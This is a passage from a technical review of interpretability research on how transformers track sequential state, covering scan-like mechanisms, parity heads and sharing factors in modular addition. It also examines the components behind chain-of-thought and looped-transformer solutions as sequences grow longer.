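The trained models fell into two groups, one with the associative pattern and one with the parity-associative pattern. In both, the length of the prefix that made no difference to the answer grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. The scores varied little across 200 pairs of S₃ sequences. Li and colleagues found no sign of sequential processing or of a fully parallel solution, even for S₃.

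The probe results agreed with the patching results in every model. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with layer depth. When Li and colleagues separated the results for S₃ sequences of 5 to 100 updates by length, the states of longer sequences became readable only at deeper layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly finds that in other transformers the state becomes more readable layer by layer on both parity and S₃. In the same experiments, though, probes could read the nesting depth of a string of brackets from the earliest layer. Nesting depth is also a running state, so not all state tracking builds up gradually across layers.

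The attention patterns also loosely fit the scan. Li and colleagues traced only connections with an attention weight above 0.95 back from the final answer. In associative models, these connections form something like a tree, with attention reaching further back and skipping more positions in later layers. Some connections are redundant and others cross. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap because the model also has to give an answer at every earlier position.

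They also set the residual stream to zero at one position at a time. In early layers, zeroing almost any position damaged the final answer. In the middle layers, the positions that mattered grew further apart with depth, and in the deepest layers no single earlier position mattered.

### Parity heads

The parity-associative algorithm was new. Every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a sequence is the sum of the individual parities modulo 2. Computing this sum is the light-switch problem, with odd rearrangements as flips, and it has a constant-depth solution. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, from 6 to 3 for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five. The model then finds the right answer with something like a scan.

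With five objects, the shortcut saves very little in theory. If every update in a sequence is even, the parity is known in advance, and the remaining problem of tracking A₅ is as hard as the original.

Patching pairs of sequences whose final states differ in parity can identify parity-associative models. In the early to middle layers of these models, roughly the third to the fifth, the last position already receives the parity of the corrupted sequence. Restoring a prefix in later layers can recover the rest of the clean state but not its parity, so the clean answer is only partly restored. Probes on S₃ also detect parity early. At around the second layer, they assign the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if the model has computed only the parity by then.

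Some heads in these models attend mainly to odd updates. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd updates than to even ones. They used lengths of 5 to 80 for S₃ and up to 50 for S₅. The highest scores were 90.1% and 86.4% in a parity-associative model of S₃, and 83.6% and 80.6% in one of S₅. No head in the associative models they list scored above 5.9%. The scores measure only attention, and Li and colleagues didn't switch these heads off to test whether the model needs them to track parity.

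They mention in passing that some parity heads cover only part of the sequence. In their examples, one head responds to odd updates around the middle and another to late ones. This could affect circuit size. In theory, a single averaging head is enough for a list of any length, but if a trained model divides the list among several heads, a circuit found on short lists may lack the heads that long lists need. They don't report the lengths at which each head becomes active, so this is only a possibility.

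### Where accuracy drops

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff length as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%. The state and its parity have the same cutoff in associative models, but parity has a longer cutoff than the state in parity-associative models. Associative models generally handled longer sequences better, and Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative models combine the rest of the state in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorisation.

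Pythia-160M reached about 100 updates with 12 layers, while the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own trained models gives about 55. The comparison is rough because Pythia-160M is wider than those models and had already been trained on text. Still, it supports the view that the line describes how many updates their models learned to track, rather than the most that 12 layers can track.

The models of S₃ also have cutoffs, even though the theory allows constant-depth solutions for S₃ at any length. So the cutoff for five objects may not be due to the theoretical limit, under which a fixed-depth transformer presumably can't track them forever. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an asymptotic limit on S₅ doesn't establish why a model errs on a finite input.

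Running out of layers is also an unlikely explanation if the model uses one layer per round. The seven rounds needed for 100 updates would be enough for 128, and twelve would be enough for 4,096. The simplest explanation is that training never required a correct answer beyond the hundredth position, so nothing made the model extend the scan further. Mozer and colleagues similarly list the result among solutions that depth-limited models learn for specific, finite lengths.

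A cutoff can also fall well within the training range. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a standard transformer trained on S₅ sequences of up to 16 updates. It performed at chance beyond 8 updates, even after training for eight times as long as the baseline. A transformer may therefore not learn a scan in a given training run, even though a scan exists and other transformers have learned something like it.

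Circuit sizes are therefore informative about state tracking only up to a model's cutoff, since a faithful circuit also reproduces the model's errors.

### Which mechanism a model learns

Li and colleagues found that the mechanisms can be distinguished early in training, so for comparisons across models they sorted the models by how accuracy varied with sequence length after 10,000 steps, instead of patching every one. Models that end up parity-associative first learn parity for all 100 positions, then learn the full state, starting with short sequences and extending to longer ones. In associative models, parity and state improve together.

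The mechanism a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and whether it had been pretrained on text, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two mechanisms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they weren't. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could also produce different mechanisms.

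Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. New models always became associative when they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents made of S₃ symbols, with statistical regularities like those of topics in text. New models trained first on parity became parity-associative, as did Pythia models that had already learned from text and would otherwise have become associative. Training first on random documents made of the same symbols had no effect.

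Gradually lengthening the training sequences, from 10 tokens to 25, 50 and 100, didn't favour either mechanism. Of five GPT-2 runs, two became associative and three parity-associative. After training on 25 tokens, all five were perfect at that length, but only the associative models could handle 50 tokens without further training. Accuracy on short sequences therefore doesn't indicate which mechanism a model has.

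In the published version, Li and colleagues added a test with instructions in ordinary language, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front". A Pythia model pretrained on text had the parity-associative pattern, while one trained from scratch looked associative, the opposite of the usual result with symbols. These are single examples, but they suggest that the wording of the task can also influence the mechanism. The swap instructions take five tokens and the rotations seven, so the patched prefixes didn't always contain the same number of updates in both runs.

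### A circuit for 8 updates and a circuit for 64

If the scan account is right, it predicts that the smallest circuit grows with the number of updates. Suppose Pythia runs an ideal scan, with one round per layer. After layer l, the vector at each position contains the product of the last 2ˡ updates, or of all updates so far if there are fewer:

| After layer | Updates combined at position 8 | Updates combined at position 64 |
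|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 (complete) | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 (complete) |
| 7 to 12 | 8 | 64 |

At position 8, the answer is ready after layer 3. Carrying it through layers 4 to 12 to the output takes no components, because the residual stream keeps whatever later layers don't overwrite. A circuit found on 8 updates can therefore omit the composing heads and MLPs of layers 4 to 6. With one head and one MLP in each composing layer, the circuit has 6 components at position 8, compared with 12 at position 64.

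On 64 updates, the 6-component circuit misses the first 56, which could have produced any arrangement. For five objects, it would therefore be right 1 time in 120, which is chance. It might do slightly better in a parity-associative model. If the early parity heads cover all 64 updates, the circuit would get the parity right but be at chance among the arrangements with that parity, so it would be right 1 time in 60 for five objects and 1 time in 3 for three.

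The growth would come in steps, because a scan needs another round only when the number of updates passes a power of two. For example, 33 and 64 updates both take six rounds. Comparing 40 updates with 60 would therefore show no growth even in a perfect scan, while comparing 8 with 64 should show three additional rounds.

The kind of ablation also affects whether the composing parts of layers 4 to 6 drop out of the circuit at 8 updates. A head has to attend to something, so at position 8 the head that normally attends eight positions back will attend elsewhere, and the MLP after it must not process the result as another group of updates. If these components then produce a nearly constant output, replacing it with its average over sequences of 8 updates changes almost nothing. Replacing it with zero might disturb later layers, and a circuit search would then keep components that do no composing.

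### What the experiments leave open

Li and colleagues call their patterns "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for each algorithm. A model that runs a scan should show the associative pattern, but a model that shows the pattern may be doing something else. They expect the real mechanisms to be more complex than the idealised ones. If a model combined updates in threes, the length of the irrelevant prefix would also grow exponentially with depth, but with a different base. "Roughly exponential" growth therefore doesn't show that 8 updates are complete after exactly three layers, or that Pythia spends one layer on each round.

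Later work sometimes treats this result as firmer than it is. *T^2MLR* (2026) cites it for the claim that a scan in ⌈log₂ N⌉ layers is the shallowest known solution for S₅ that transformers can learn. Li and colleagues didn't search for the smallest number of layers that works at a given length, so their result only weakly supports an exact layer count.

Patching the stream at a whole prefix also reveals little about individual components, because it replaces everything that all the heads and MLPs up to that layer have written there. One model might have a single head in layer 4 that attends eight positions back, and another might split the same work among five heads, each for a different range of lengths. The grids could look alike, but the second model's circuit would gain heads within a layer, as well as more layers, as sequences got longer. The 12 components at position 64 in the worked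 example are the smallest version of the mechanism, and a trained model could need many more.

The evidence also doesn't show that the later layers are idle on short sequences. Even if a probe can read the state after layer 3, later MLPs may still have to convert it into the form the model uses to produce its output. Those MLPs would belong to the circuits for both 8 and 64 updates. If there are many of them, the extra parts that compose updates in the 64-update circuit would be a small fraction of the total, and a search with a loose threshold could easily miss the growth.

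The main grids show only how the first update moves through the model, because it is the only update that differs between the two runs. Zeroing out positions tests the rest of the sequence, but again without separating heads. The increase from 6 components to 12 is a prediction from the scan account, since Li and colleagues didn't search for a minimal set of components or plot circuit size against length.

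## Modular addition learned at one length and at many

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a transformer has one mechanism for tracking permutations and uses more of its layers on longer lists. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measure how much training data transformers need and argue instead that transformers learn a separate solution for each number of updates. If they are right, a circuit that covers every length in a range is a collection of smaller circuits, and it grows as the range gets longer.

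The main task is addition modulo m. The input is a list of n numbers from 0 to m − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by m. Each number is one token and one update. Another task is composing permutations of five objects (S₅).

The transformer follows GPT-2's design, with 6 layers and a width of 256. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store everything they retain in a single hidden vector. These included a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, and a dense state-space model, which multiplies the hidden vector at each step by a matrix that depends on the current token. They added Mamba, a more widely used state-space model, for the comparison across lengths.

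### How many sequences a model needs

They measured the minimal sample size N*, the smallest number of training sequences from which a model learns the task. For each candidate size, they trained up to 15 copies of the model, using three learning rates and five random seeds. If at least one copy solved new sequences of the same lengths, they tried a smaller training set, and otherwise a larger one. N* therefore describes the best run rather than a typical one. The whole study took over 200,000 training runs.

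They repeated the search with three kinds of supervision. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and the model has to produce the following:

| Supervision | Required output |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0, after the whole list |
| Chain of thought | 2 3 3 1 0, one total at a time, after the whole list |
| Aligned chain of thought | 2 3 3 1 0, each total at the token that completes it |

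The aligned format is the one Li and colleagues used.

Transformers did best with chain of thought. With lengths drawn evenly from 2 to 20 and m = 5, they needed about 1,700 sequences with chain of thought and 2 million in the aligned format. In the aligned format, the LSTM needed only 80 sequences and the dense state-space model needed 10. With outcome supervision, the transformer failed to learn lengths up to 10 modulo 5 at any size tried, while the LSTM needed 707 sequences. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar gap for permutations of three objects, where a transformer fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones.

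### The sharing factor

Suppose a model learns one addition step and reuses it at every length. Practice on lists of 4 should then help with lists of 10, and learning all lengths together should take much less data than learning each one in a separate model. Ebrahimi and colleagues turn this into a ratio, the sharing factor:

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

Here N*ₙ is the minimal sample size for a model trained only on length n, and N*_joint is the minimal sample size for one model that learns every length from 2 to L.

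Suppose, using invented numbers, that lengths 2, 3 and 4 need 100, 200 and 300 sequences when learned separately, or 600 in total. If one model needs only 150 sequences to learn all three, κ is 600/150, or 4, and training on some lengths has helped the model learn others. If it needs 600, κ is 1, which Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret as the model learning a separate solution for each length. If it needs 1,200, κ is 0.5, and they conclude that the solutions compete for the model's capacity.

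The table gives their values for addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10. The figure in brackets is the accuracy on lists of 20 numbers after training on lengths 2 to 10 with as much data as possible, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.82 (below 0.05) | 21.09 (0.93) | 35.13 (1.00) |
| Chain of thought | 0.28 (below 0.05) | 1.03 (0.01) | 1.11 (0.00) |
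| Aligned chain of thought | 1.12 (below 0.05) | 4.10 (1.00) | 9.83 (1.00) |

The 0.82 presumably comes from a shorter range, since the transformer never learned length 10 with outcome supervision.

Every model with a sharing factor well above 1 handled lists twice as long as any in training, while every model with a factor near or below 1 failed on them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report the same pattern on S₅, where Mamba also shows little sharing, though more than the transformer. They repeated the analysis with small transformers built like Pythia and Llama 3 and again found similar factors on both tasks. These variants encode positions by rotating the query and key vectors, so attention depends on the distance between tokens. The low factors are therefore not specific to GPT-2's position embeddings, which use a separate learned vector for each position.

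*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* states in its lay summary that transformers "tend to learn separate solutions for different numbers of updates". The paper infers this claim about mechanisms from the amount of data, without searching for circuits in any of these models.

### Other reasons for a low factor

The LSTM shows most clearly that a factor near 1 can arise without separate circuits, at least if one counts whole components. Its single recurrent layer applies the same weights to every token of every list, so it has no separate components to assign to separate lengths, yet its factor with chain of thought is still only 1.03. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to memory, because the LSTM has to hold the whole list in one vector before it can write out the totals, and that seems plausible.

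The factor also depends on the mix of lengths in the joint training set. In the main comparison, the set draws evenly on all lengths, so if it has enough examples of the hardest length, it has just as many of each easier one, whether or not the model needs them.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model runs a scan that needs one round for lists of 2, two for lists of 3 or 4, three for lists of 5 to 8, and four for lists of 9 or 10. Learning a length separately takes 100, 200, 300 or 400 sequences, depending on whether it needs one, two, three or four rounds, for a total of 2,500 across the nine lengths. If the lengths share nothing, the joint set needs 400 sequences of each, or 3,600 in all. If lists of 9 and 10 use the same four rounds, 400 sequences of the two lengths together are enough, so the joint set needs only 200 of each length, or 1,800 in all. The table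 also shows the case where each extra round multiplies the number of sequences a length needs by ten, from 10 up to 10,000.

| Cost of an extra round | κ if lengths share nothing | κ if they share rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more sequences | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Ten times as many sequences | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A model that uses a shared mechanism can therefore score lower (0.54) than one that learns a separate solution for each length (0.69), if the amount of data it needs rises more steeply with length. The effect is weaker in practice for short lists, because there are only 25 lists of two numbers modulo 5 and the training set soon runs out of new ones. Still, when longer lists are harder to learn, a model that shares nothing between lengths should score below 1. The transformer needed 528 aligned sequences to learn length 5 alone and 3,900 to learn length 10 alone, so its factor of 1.12 may well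 reflect some sharing.

This doesn't account for the 0.28 factor with chain of thought, where the amount of data needed barely depends on length. The transformer needed 33 sequences for length 5 and 30 for length 10. At about 30 each, nine lengths would need about 270 sequences, but the joint task took about 1,100. A more likely explanation is that the joint task also requires the model to learn how to locate the next number to add. When every list has 10 numbers, that number is always the same distance from the running total, and an attention head can learn the distance. When lengths vary, the distance varies too, so learning to locate the number takes more data even if the addition is the same at every length. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret the low factor as interference between solutions, and the data requirements alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

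### What short lists teach about longer ones

The study's short-to-long condition shows more directly what carries over from one length to the next. In this condition, the training set contains every available sequence of length 2 before any of length 3, and so on. For lengths up to 10 modulo 5, the transformer's N* was 2.4 million with either form of chain of thought. There are 2,441,400 sequences of 2 to 9 numbers modulo 5, so the transformer seems to have succeeded only at about the point where sequences of length 10 first entered the training set, even though it had seen practically every shorter one. The match also holds for other moduli. With m = 20 and lengths up to 5, there are 168,400 shorter sequences, and N* with chain of thought was 168,600.

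The dense state-space model needed 25 aligned sequences for lengths up to 30 in the same condition. Since a fifth of the two-number lists were set aside for validation, those 25 sequences were about 20 lists of two numbers and 5 of three. The model apparently learned the step from these and repeated it.

This looks like strong support for separate solutions, but the number of length-10 lists the transformer needed afterwards complicates the picture. For parity (m = 2) there are 1,020 lists of length 2 to 9, of which about 820 were available for training. Subtracting those from N* gives a rough estimate of how many lists of length 10 the model needed after learning from the shorter ones:

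| Supervision | N* for lengths 2 to 10, short to long | Of these, lists of length 10 | N* for length 10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 913 | about 95 | 364 |
| Chain of thought | 824 | about 5 | 16 |
| Aligned chain of thought | 856 | about 40 | 121 |

Each remainder is between a quarter and a third of the number of examples the model needed without the shorter lists. These estimates are crude because the search for N* is noisy and the validation split is only approximately known. Still, if the model learned an entirely separate solution for each length, training on shorter lists should not have reduced the number of examples it needed. The transformer seems to reuse part of what it learned from the shorter lists, though it still needs some examples of the new length.

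The model would have to learn from those examples how to handle new positions. In a GPT-2-style model, the vector for a position stays at its random starting value until a training sequence is long enough to reach it. A list of 10, with any totals written after it, takes up more positions than a list of 9, so its last positions are new to the model. The model could therefore fail on the first list of 10 even if its addition mechanism works at every length.

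In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. One model applied a single transformer block once per swap, so its components were certain to be the same at all lengths. It was perfect on new lists of 2 to 10 swaps, with or without information about absolute positions. On lists of 11 to 19 swaps, it got 90.6% of the final arrangements entirely right without that information, but only 18.0% with it. When they also wrote each swap as several words instead of one token, the score fell to 0.3%.

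All three versions reuse one block, so none can have a separate set of heads for each length, yet two of them transfer poorly. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different components for different lengths. A transformer with seven separate layers and no positional encoding scored 28.1% on the same lists, better than the looped block with absolute positions.

### Separate circuits, nested circuits, or separate neurons

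The number of components also makes complete separation implausible. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer has 30 components, with 4 heads and one MLP in each of 6 layers. With chain of thought, it learned addition modulo 5 at all 29 lengths from 2 to 30. If the circuits for each length shared no components, each would have about one head or MLP, which is too few to find two numbers and add them. If the solutions are separate, they must share heads and MLPs and differ inside them. The six MLPs contain 6,144 neurons, which leaves room for such differences.

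Such a mixed solution could work for addition if one head averages the numbers in the list, as in the light-switch example. Four numbers that total 8 and five numbers that total 10 both have an average of 2, but the answers modulo 5 are 3 and 0. The MLP therefore also needs the length, and it could have separate neurons to convert averages into answers for each length. The circuit would still consist of one head and one MLP, but each new length would need its own training data, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found. This shortcut doesn't work for S₅, where the order of updates matters, so the low factors there need another explanation.

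A scan is one candidate. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the finding that transformers solve these tasks with something like a scan, and they treat it as another sign that transformers lack a reusable step. The two accounts overlap because each layer in a scan has its own weights, so training the first layer to combine pairs doesn't automatically train the fourth to combine groups of eight. Longer lists would use the same early layers as short ones but need new training data for the later layers.

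The training conditions differ too. Li and colleagues' models had to give the state after every token, so each sequence trained them on all lengths up to 100, which may favour a mechanism that works at every length. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with aligned supervision only on lists of 10 also practises every shorter length, because it has to give the running total at each token. In that format, N*₁₀ doesn't really measure what learning a single length requires.

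For circuit size, the accounts have different consequences. With separate circuits, the circuit for 10 updates need not be larger than the circuit for 4, and only their union has to grow. With a scan, the circuit for 10 is larger because it contains the circuit for 4 plus further rounds. A direct test would train one model on all lengths from 2 to 10, find the smallest circuit for each length at the same faithfulness, and then run each circuit on the other lengths. The predictions below are for idealised versions, counting heads and MLPs as whole components:

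| Test | Separate circuits | Scan | Shared head and MLP with separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for 4 on lists of 10 | fails | fails | works |
| Circuit for 10 on lists of 4 | fails | works | works |
| Circuit for 5 on lists of 8 | fails | works | works |
| Union over lengths 2 to 10 | larger than any one circuit | the circuit for 10 | the same as for any one length |

To distinguish separate circuits from a scan, the researcher would run the long circuit on short lists, because the short circuit fails on long lists in both cases. To distinguish a scan from separate neurons, the researcher would compare lengths on either side of a power of two, such as 4 and 5, and then repeat the search with neurons as the units.

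The averages used to ablate the rest of the model would have to come from lists of the length being tested. Otherwise, a circuit found on lists of 10 might fail on lists of 4 only because the averages came from longer lists. It would also help to search twice at the same length, on different samples, to see how much circuits vary when the number of updates is fixed. If the circuits for lengths 5 and 8 overlap at least as much as two circuits for length 8 do, there is no reason to think the model treats those lengths separately.

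## Chain of thought and looped transformers: one step repeated

A scan needs new components for longer lists because every layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. A model can avoid this by writing out each intermediate state and continuing from the one it has just written (chain of thought), or by running the same block of layers repeatedly (a looped transformer). In both designs, the components that apply one update can also apply later ones. Trained models may not reuse components this way, and researchers have now examined the internals of both kinds.

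### Writing out every state

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style models to read a list of updates m₁ … mₙ and then write the states q₁ … qₙ in order. The model needs only the previous state qᵢ₋₁ and the update mᵢ to write qᵢ.

Zhang and colleagues used three systems with 60 states each: addition modulo 60, the 12 even arrangements of four objects combined with a counter modulo 5, and A₅, the even arrangements of five objects. Transformers using chain of thought were nearly perfectly accurate on all three, and the researchers report success on sequences 100 times longer than the number of layers in the model. Without the written states, transformers failed on long sequences.

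They also trained models on sequences whose updates all came from one subset, such as the rotations of three objects, and then tested them on sequences that mixed all kinds of updates. Accuracy stayed perfect, as expected if a model combines the last written state with the next update, because training included every such pair. A model that relied on patterns across the whole input should have failed, because no training input contained such a mixture.

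### The components behind one written state

To find the components involved, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching on one head or MLP at a time, from a prompt whose next state is q′ into one whose next state is q. The score for that component is

½ · [ (P\*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P\*(q)) / P\*(q) ]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* the same probability afterwards. If patching raises q′ from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers q from 0.9 to 0.3 (invented numbers), the score is ½ · (49 + 2) = 25.5. Had q′ started at 0.001, the score would be about 250 for almost the same change in behaviour. The scores are therefore better for ranking components than for deciding how many belong in the circuit.

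On A₅, the first MLP and the late MLPs stood out. The first MLP turns the token at the position of the update mᵢ into a form that later layers can use. The late MLPs produce the new state at the last position, and the last MLP alone accounts for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Zhang and colleagues write that the circuit "hardly changed" from one step to the next.

Patching individual attention heads had little effect. But an MLP works on one position at a time, so some head must carry mᵢ to the last position. Several heads probably do this, and patching one changes little because the others still carry mᵢ. The patching results therefore don't identify a minimal circuit, and Zhang and colleagues don't report running the components found by patching with the rest of the model ablated.

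They then looked inside the late MLPs. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of an update and a previous state, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given new state. For each neuron, they took the 60 pairs on which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of the 60 matched, compared with 1 expected by chance. By this fairly loose test, 90.0% of neurons in the last MLP were assigned to a state, 79.6% in the second-to-last and 38.7% in the third-to-last. For 15.5% of the last MLP's neurons, all 60 pairs matched.

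At a given step, two prompts activate almost the same neurons if they lead to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they don't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model contains a finite-state automaton, a table that gives the next state for each current state and update.

The active neurons may differ from step to step, though. Of the most active neurons at a step, 79.7% were assigned to the correct state, but these made up only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that different steps activate different neurons, but it could also reflect how many of the most active neurons they counted. If they are right, the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit would stay the same while the number of neurons grew with the number of steps, at least until every neuron for each state was in use.

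### Skipped and incorrect states

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly left out some of the written states during training. At the fourth step, probes could then read the next three states from the last position, with the later states becoming readable in deeper layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these states, the one after it disappeared too. The model therefore seems to work through skipped updates one after another in successive layers. If so, a written step that covers three updates should need a deeper circuit than a step that covers one, although the researchers didn't compare the circuits.

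They also tested models on texts with errors. Incorrect states earlier in the text hardly affected accuracy as long as the most recent state was correct. An error in the most recent state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. This would be expected if the model relies on the last written state, because in these systems the right update applied to a wrong state always gives a wrong state.

Training on texts with such errors raised the figure to 89.6%. Those models recovered the correct previous state from an earlier position. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe's accuracy at finding the correct new state fell from more than 90% to almost zero. The same block had little effect on a model trained on clean text. So even for a single update, the components involved depend on the training data.

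### One block, run many times

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two looped transformers. Each repeats a block of three layers, with two attention heads and an MLP per layer (9 components in total), and has no positional encoding. In the main task, the input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to follow the relations through an invented knowledge graph whose facts it learned in training. Each relation is one update and maps different entities to different entities, so no information about the starting entity is lost. Training covered up to 11 updates and rewarded only the final answer.

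The two models differ mainly in how often they run the block:

- MR-Loop runs it once per input token, not counting the end marker, and adds the original input again before each loop. It gives its answer at the end marker.
- DR-Loop receives the input once. In training, the number of loops varied randomly between 2 and 8, whatever the length of the list.

In MR-Loop, the end marker holds the current entity. On each loop, the marker attends to the next relation in the list, and the block applies that relation to the entity. On lists of 14 updates, applying the model's own output layer at the marker gave the correct intermediate entity every time, but applying it at the relations being used almost never did.

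Liang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the marker's vector with the one from a run on a different list, leaving the relations unchanged. If the marker holds the entity, the model should apply the next relation in the original list to the entity from the other list. In lists of 19 updates, it did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range.

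The model must also avoid using a relation twice. Liang and colleagues replaced the vector of the fourteenth relation with the vector the same relation has two loops after its use. The model then skipped the relation, and accuracy on that update fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. When they added the average difference between "not yet used" and "already used" vectors, calculated from relations 5 to 11, accuracy returned to 93.8%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The model therefore seems to mark used relations the same way inside and outside the training range.

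Attention between neighbouring relations moves this marking along the list. Removing it after the eleventh relation reduced accuracy on the later intermediate entities from 84.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy on the earlier ones stayed at 94.0%.

DR-Loop uses the same kind of block differently. The current entity appears at each relation's position in turn, advancing one or two positions per loop. An entity that stays in place for too long becomes nearly useless for the next update. The output layer could still decode one such entity in 96.9% of cases five loops after it first appeared, but when the researchers used this older vector, the highest average probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Decoding a state therefore doesn't show that the model can still compute with it.

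The two models show that sharing components across loops doesn't determine the algorithm. Liang and colleagues also found MR-Loop's general arrangement in models trained on other tasks, but the heads and timing varied. They don't claim a universal circuit.

A correct answer on a long list also doesn't always require tracking every update. Another of their tasks computes xs + 1 modulo M from the current state s and the next number x. If M is 50 and x is 10 twice in a row, the result is 100s + 11, which is 11 modulo 50 whatever s was, so the earlier updates don't affect the answer. For M = 50, MR-Loop handled longer lists than in training, although its early intermediate states were hard to read. On such tasks, the answer can depend on far fewer updates than the list contains, so a small circuit for a long list would not be surprising.

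### What stays constant and what grows

The table compares idealised versions of both designs with the scan. Chain of thought is assumed to use the first MLP, one head and the last three MLPs of a 12-layer model for each written state. The looped model is assumed to run one loop per update and to need all 9 components, only at the end marker. Each cell gives the numbers for 8 and 64 updates.

| Mechanism | Shared count | Unrolled count | Layers run one after another |
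|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 6 and 12 | 14 and 126 | 3 and 6 |
| Chain of thought | 5 and 5 | 40 and 320 | 96 and 768 |
| Looped block | 9 and 9 | 72 and 576 | 24 and 192 |

The unrolled count for the looped model counts a component once per loop, since otherwise all the work at the marker would count only once. The true number must be larger because the model also updates the relations' vectors. Both designs keep the shared count constant, but their depth grows linearly, while a scan's depth grows logarithmically.

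The flat shared count is stronger evidence in the GPT-2-sized model than in the looped model. The looped model has only 9 components, so we know without an experiment that its smallest circuit can't exceed 9 at any length. The GPT-2-sized model has 156 heads and MLPs, and training could have produced a model that used different ones for different steps, but the important MLPs stayed the same.

With chain of thought, the size of the circuit researchers find may also depend on how they test it. If they supply the correct earlier states and ask only for the next one, each prediction depends on a single update. Predicting the state at step 40 is then no harder than at step 4, apart from finding the right update. To test the circuit on 40 updates, they have to let it continue from its own output. Suppose it matches the full model 99% of the time at each step and the errors are independent. It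 then reproduces every state for a list of 4 updates 96% of the time, but for a list of 40 only 67% of the time. A circuit of constant size can therefore become less faithful as the list grows, and a search that requires the same faithfulness at every length might add components to make each step more reliable.

### Why the same components fail on longer lists

Zhang and colleagues trained a version without positional encoding on sequences of up to 20 updates. It got 99% of sequences entirely right at 20 updates, 52.7% at 23, 8.8% at 25 and none at 30. If the chance of error at each step had stayed the same, the model would still have got nearly 99% right at 25, so the steps must have become less reliable.

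Liang and colleagues' looped models also failed gradually. The table gives DR-Loop's result for the number of loops that worked best, which the researchers chose afterwards.

| Updates | MR-Loop | DR-Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

One experiment shows that MR-Loop can fail on an update that the same components handle correctly in a shorter list. Liang and colleagues made pairs of lists that share their first 19 relations. One list ends there, and the other continues to 29. On relations 12 to 19, the model produced the correct intermediate entity 84.0% of the time in the short list and 5.5% in the long one. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vectors of the shared relations were the same in both runs, and only the end marker could attend to the ten extra relations. When the researchers copied the marker's vector from the short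 run into the long run before each of these updates, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The extra relations, which the model didn't need yet, had corrupted the marker's vector.

The marking of used relations also weakens. The difference between a relation in use and one already used shrinks from 28.0 at the eleventh relation to 9.1 at the twenty-third, measured along a direction estimated within the training range. In a separate sample of 64 lists at each of the two longer lengths, 85 runs went wrong early enough to have time to recover, but none returned to the correct path and stayed on it. In the lists of 29, the first error came on average at around the eighth update, well within the training range.

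Training can greatly increase the number of updates a looped transformer handles before it fails. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, looped the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They trained the output of loop k to give the state after k moves, and rescaled the vectors after every loop to keep their size from drifting. Trained on at most 32 moves of five objects, this model got 95.5% of the final arrangements right at 512 moves, averaged over six runs that varied considerably. The same pretrained model with chain of thought got 0.8%, which is chance. In related experiments, leaving out the rescaling reduced the reachable length from at least 16 times the training length to less than 2.2 times. Even the successful models lost the answer if they kept looping for more than a few steps after the last move.

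A larger block also helps, but only on lists of moderate length. Jung and colleagues trained a one-layer looped block with 5 components on lists of 2 to 10 swaps. It did well on slightly longer lists but got only 4.6% of lists with 20 to 40 swaps right. A block with four layers, twice the width and 36 components got 35.1% right. Both were close to zero at 40 to 80 swaps. Running more loops than swaps gave modest gains, which shrank as the number of loops rose further. The larger block may need more of its components for 30 swaps than for 5, but its greater width may also explain its higher accuracy, and no one has searched either block for circuits.

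### A shared step despite little shared data

These results seem to conflict with the low sharing factor of 0.28 that Ebrahimi and colleagues measured for transformers with chain of thought. If the same MLPs apply every update, training on short lists should help with long ones.

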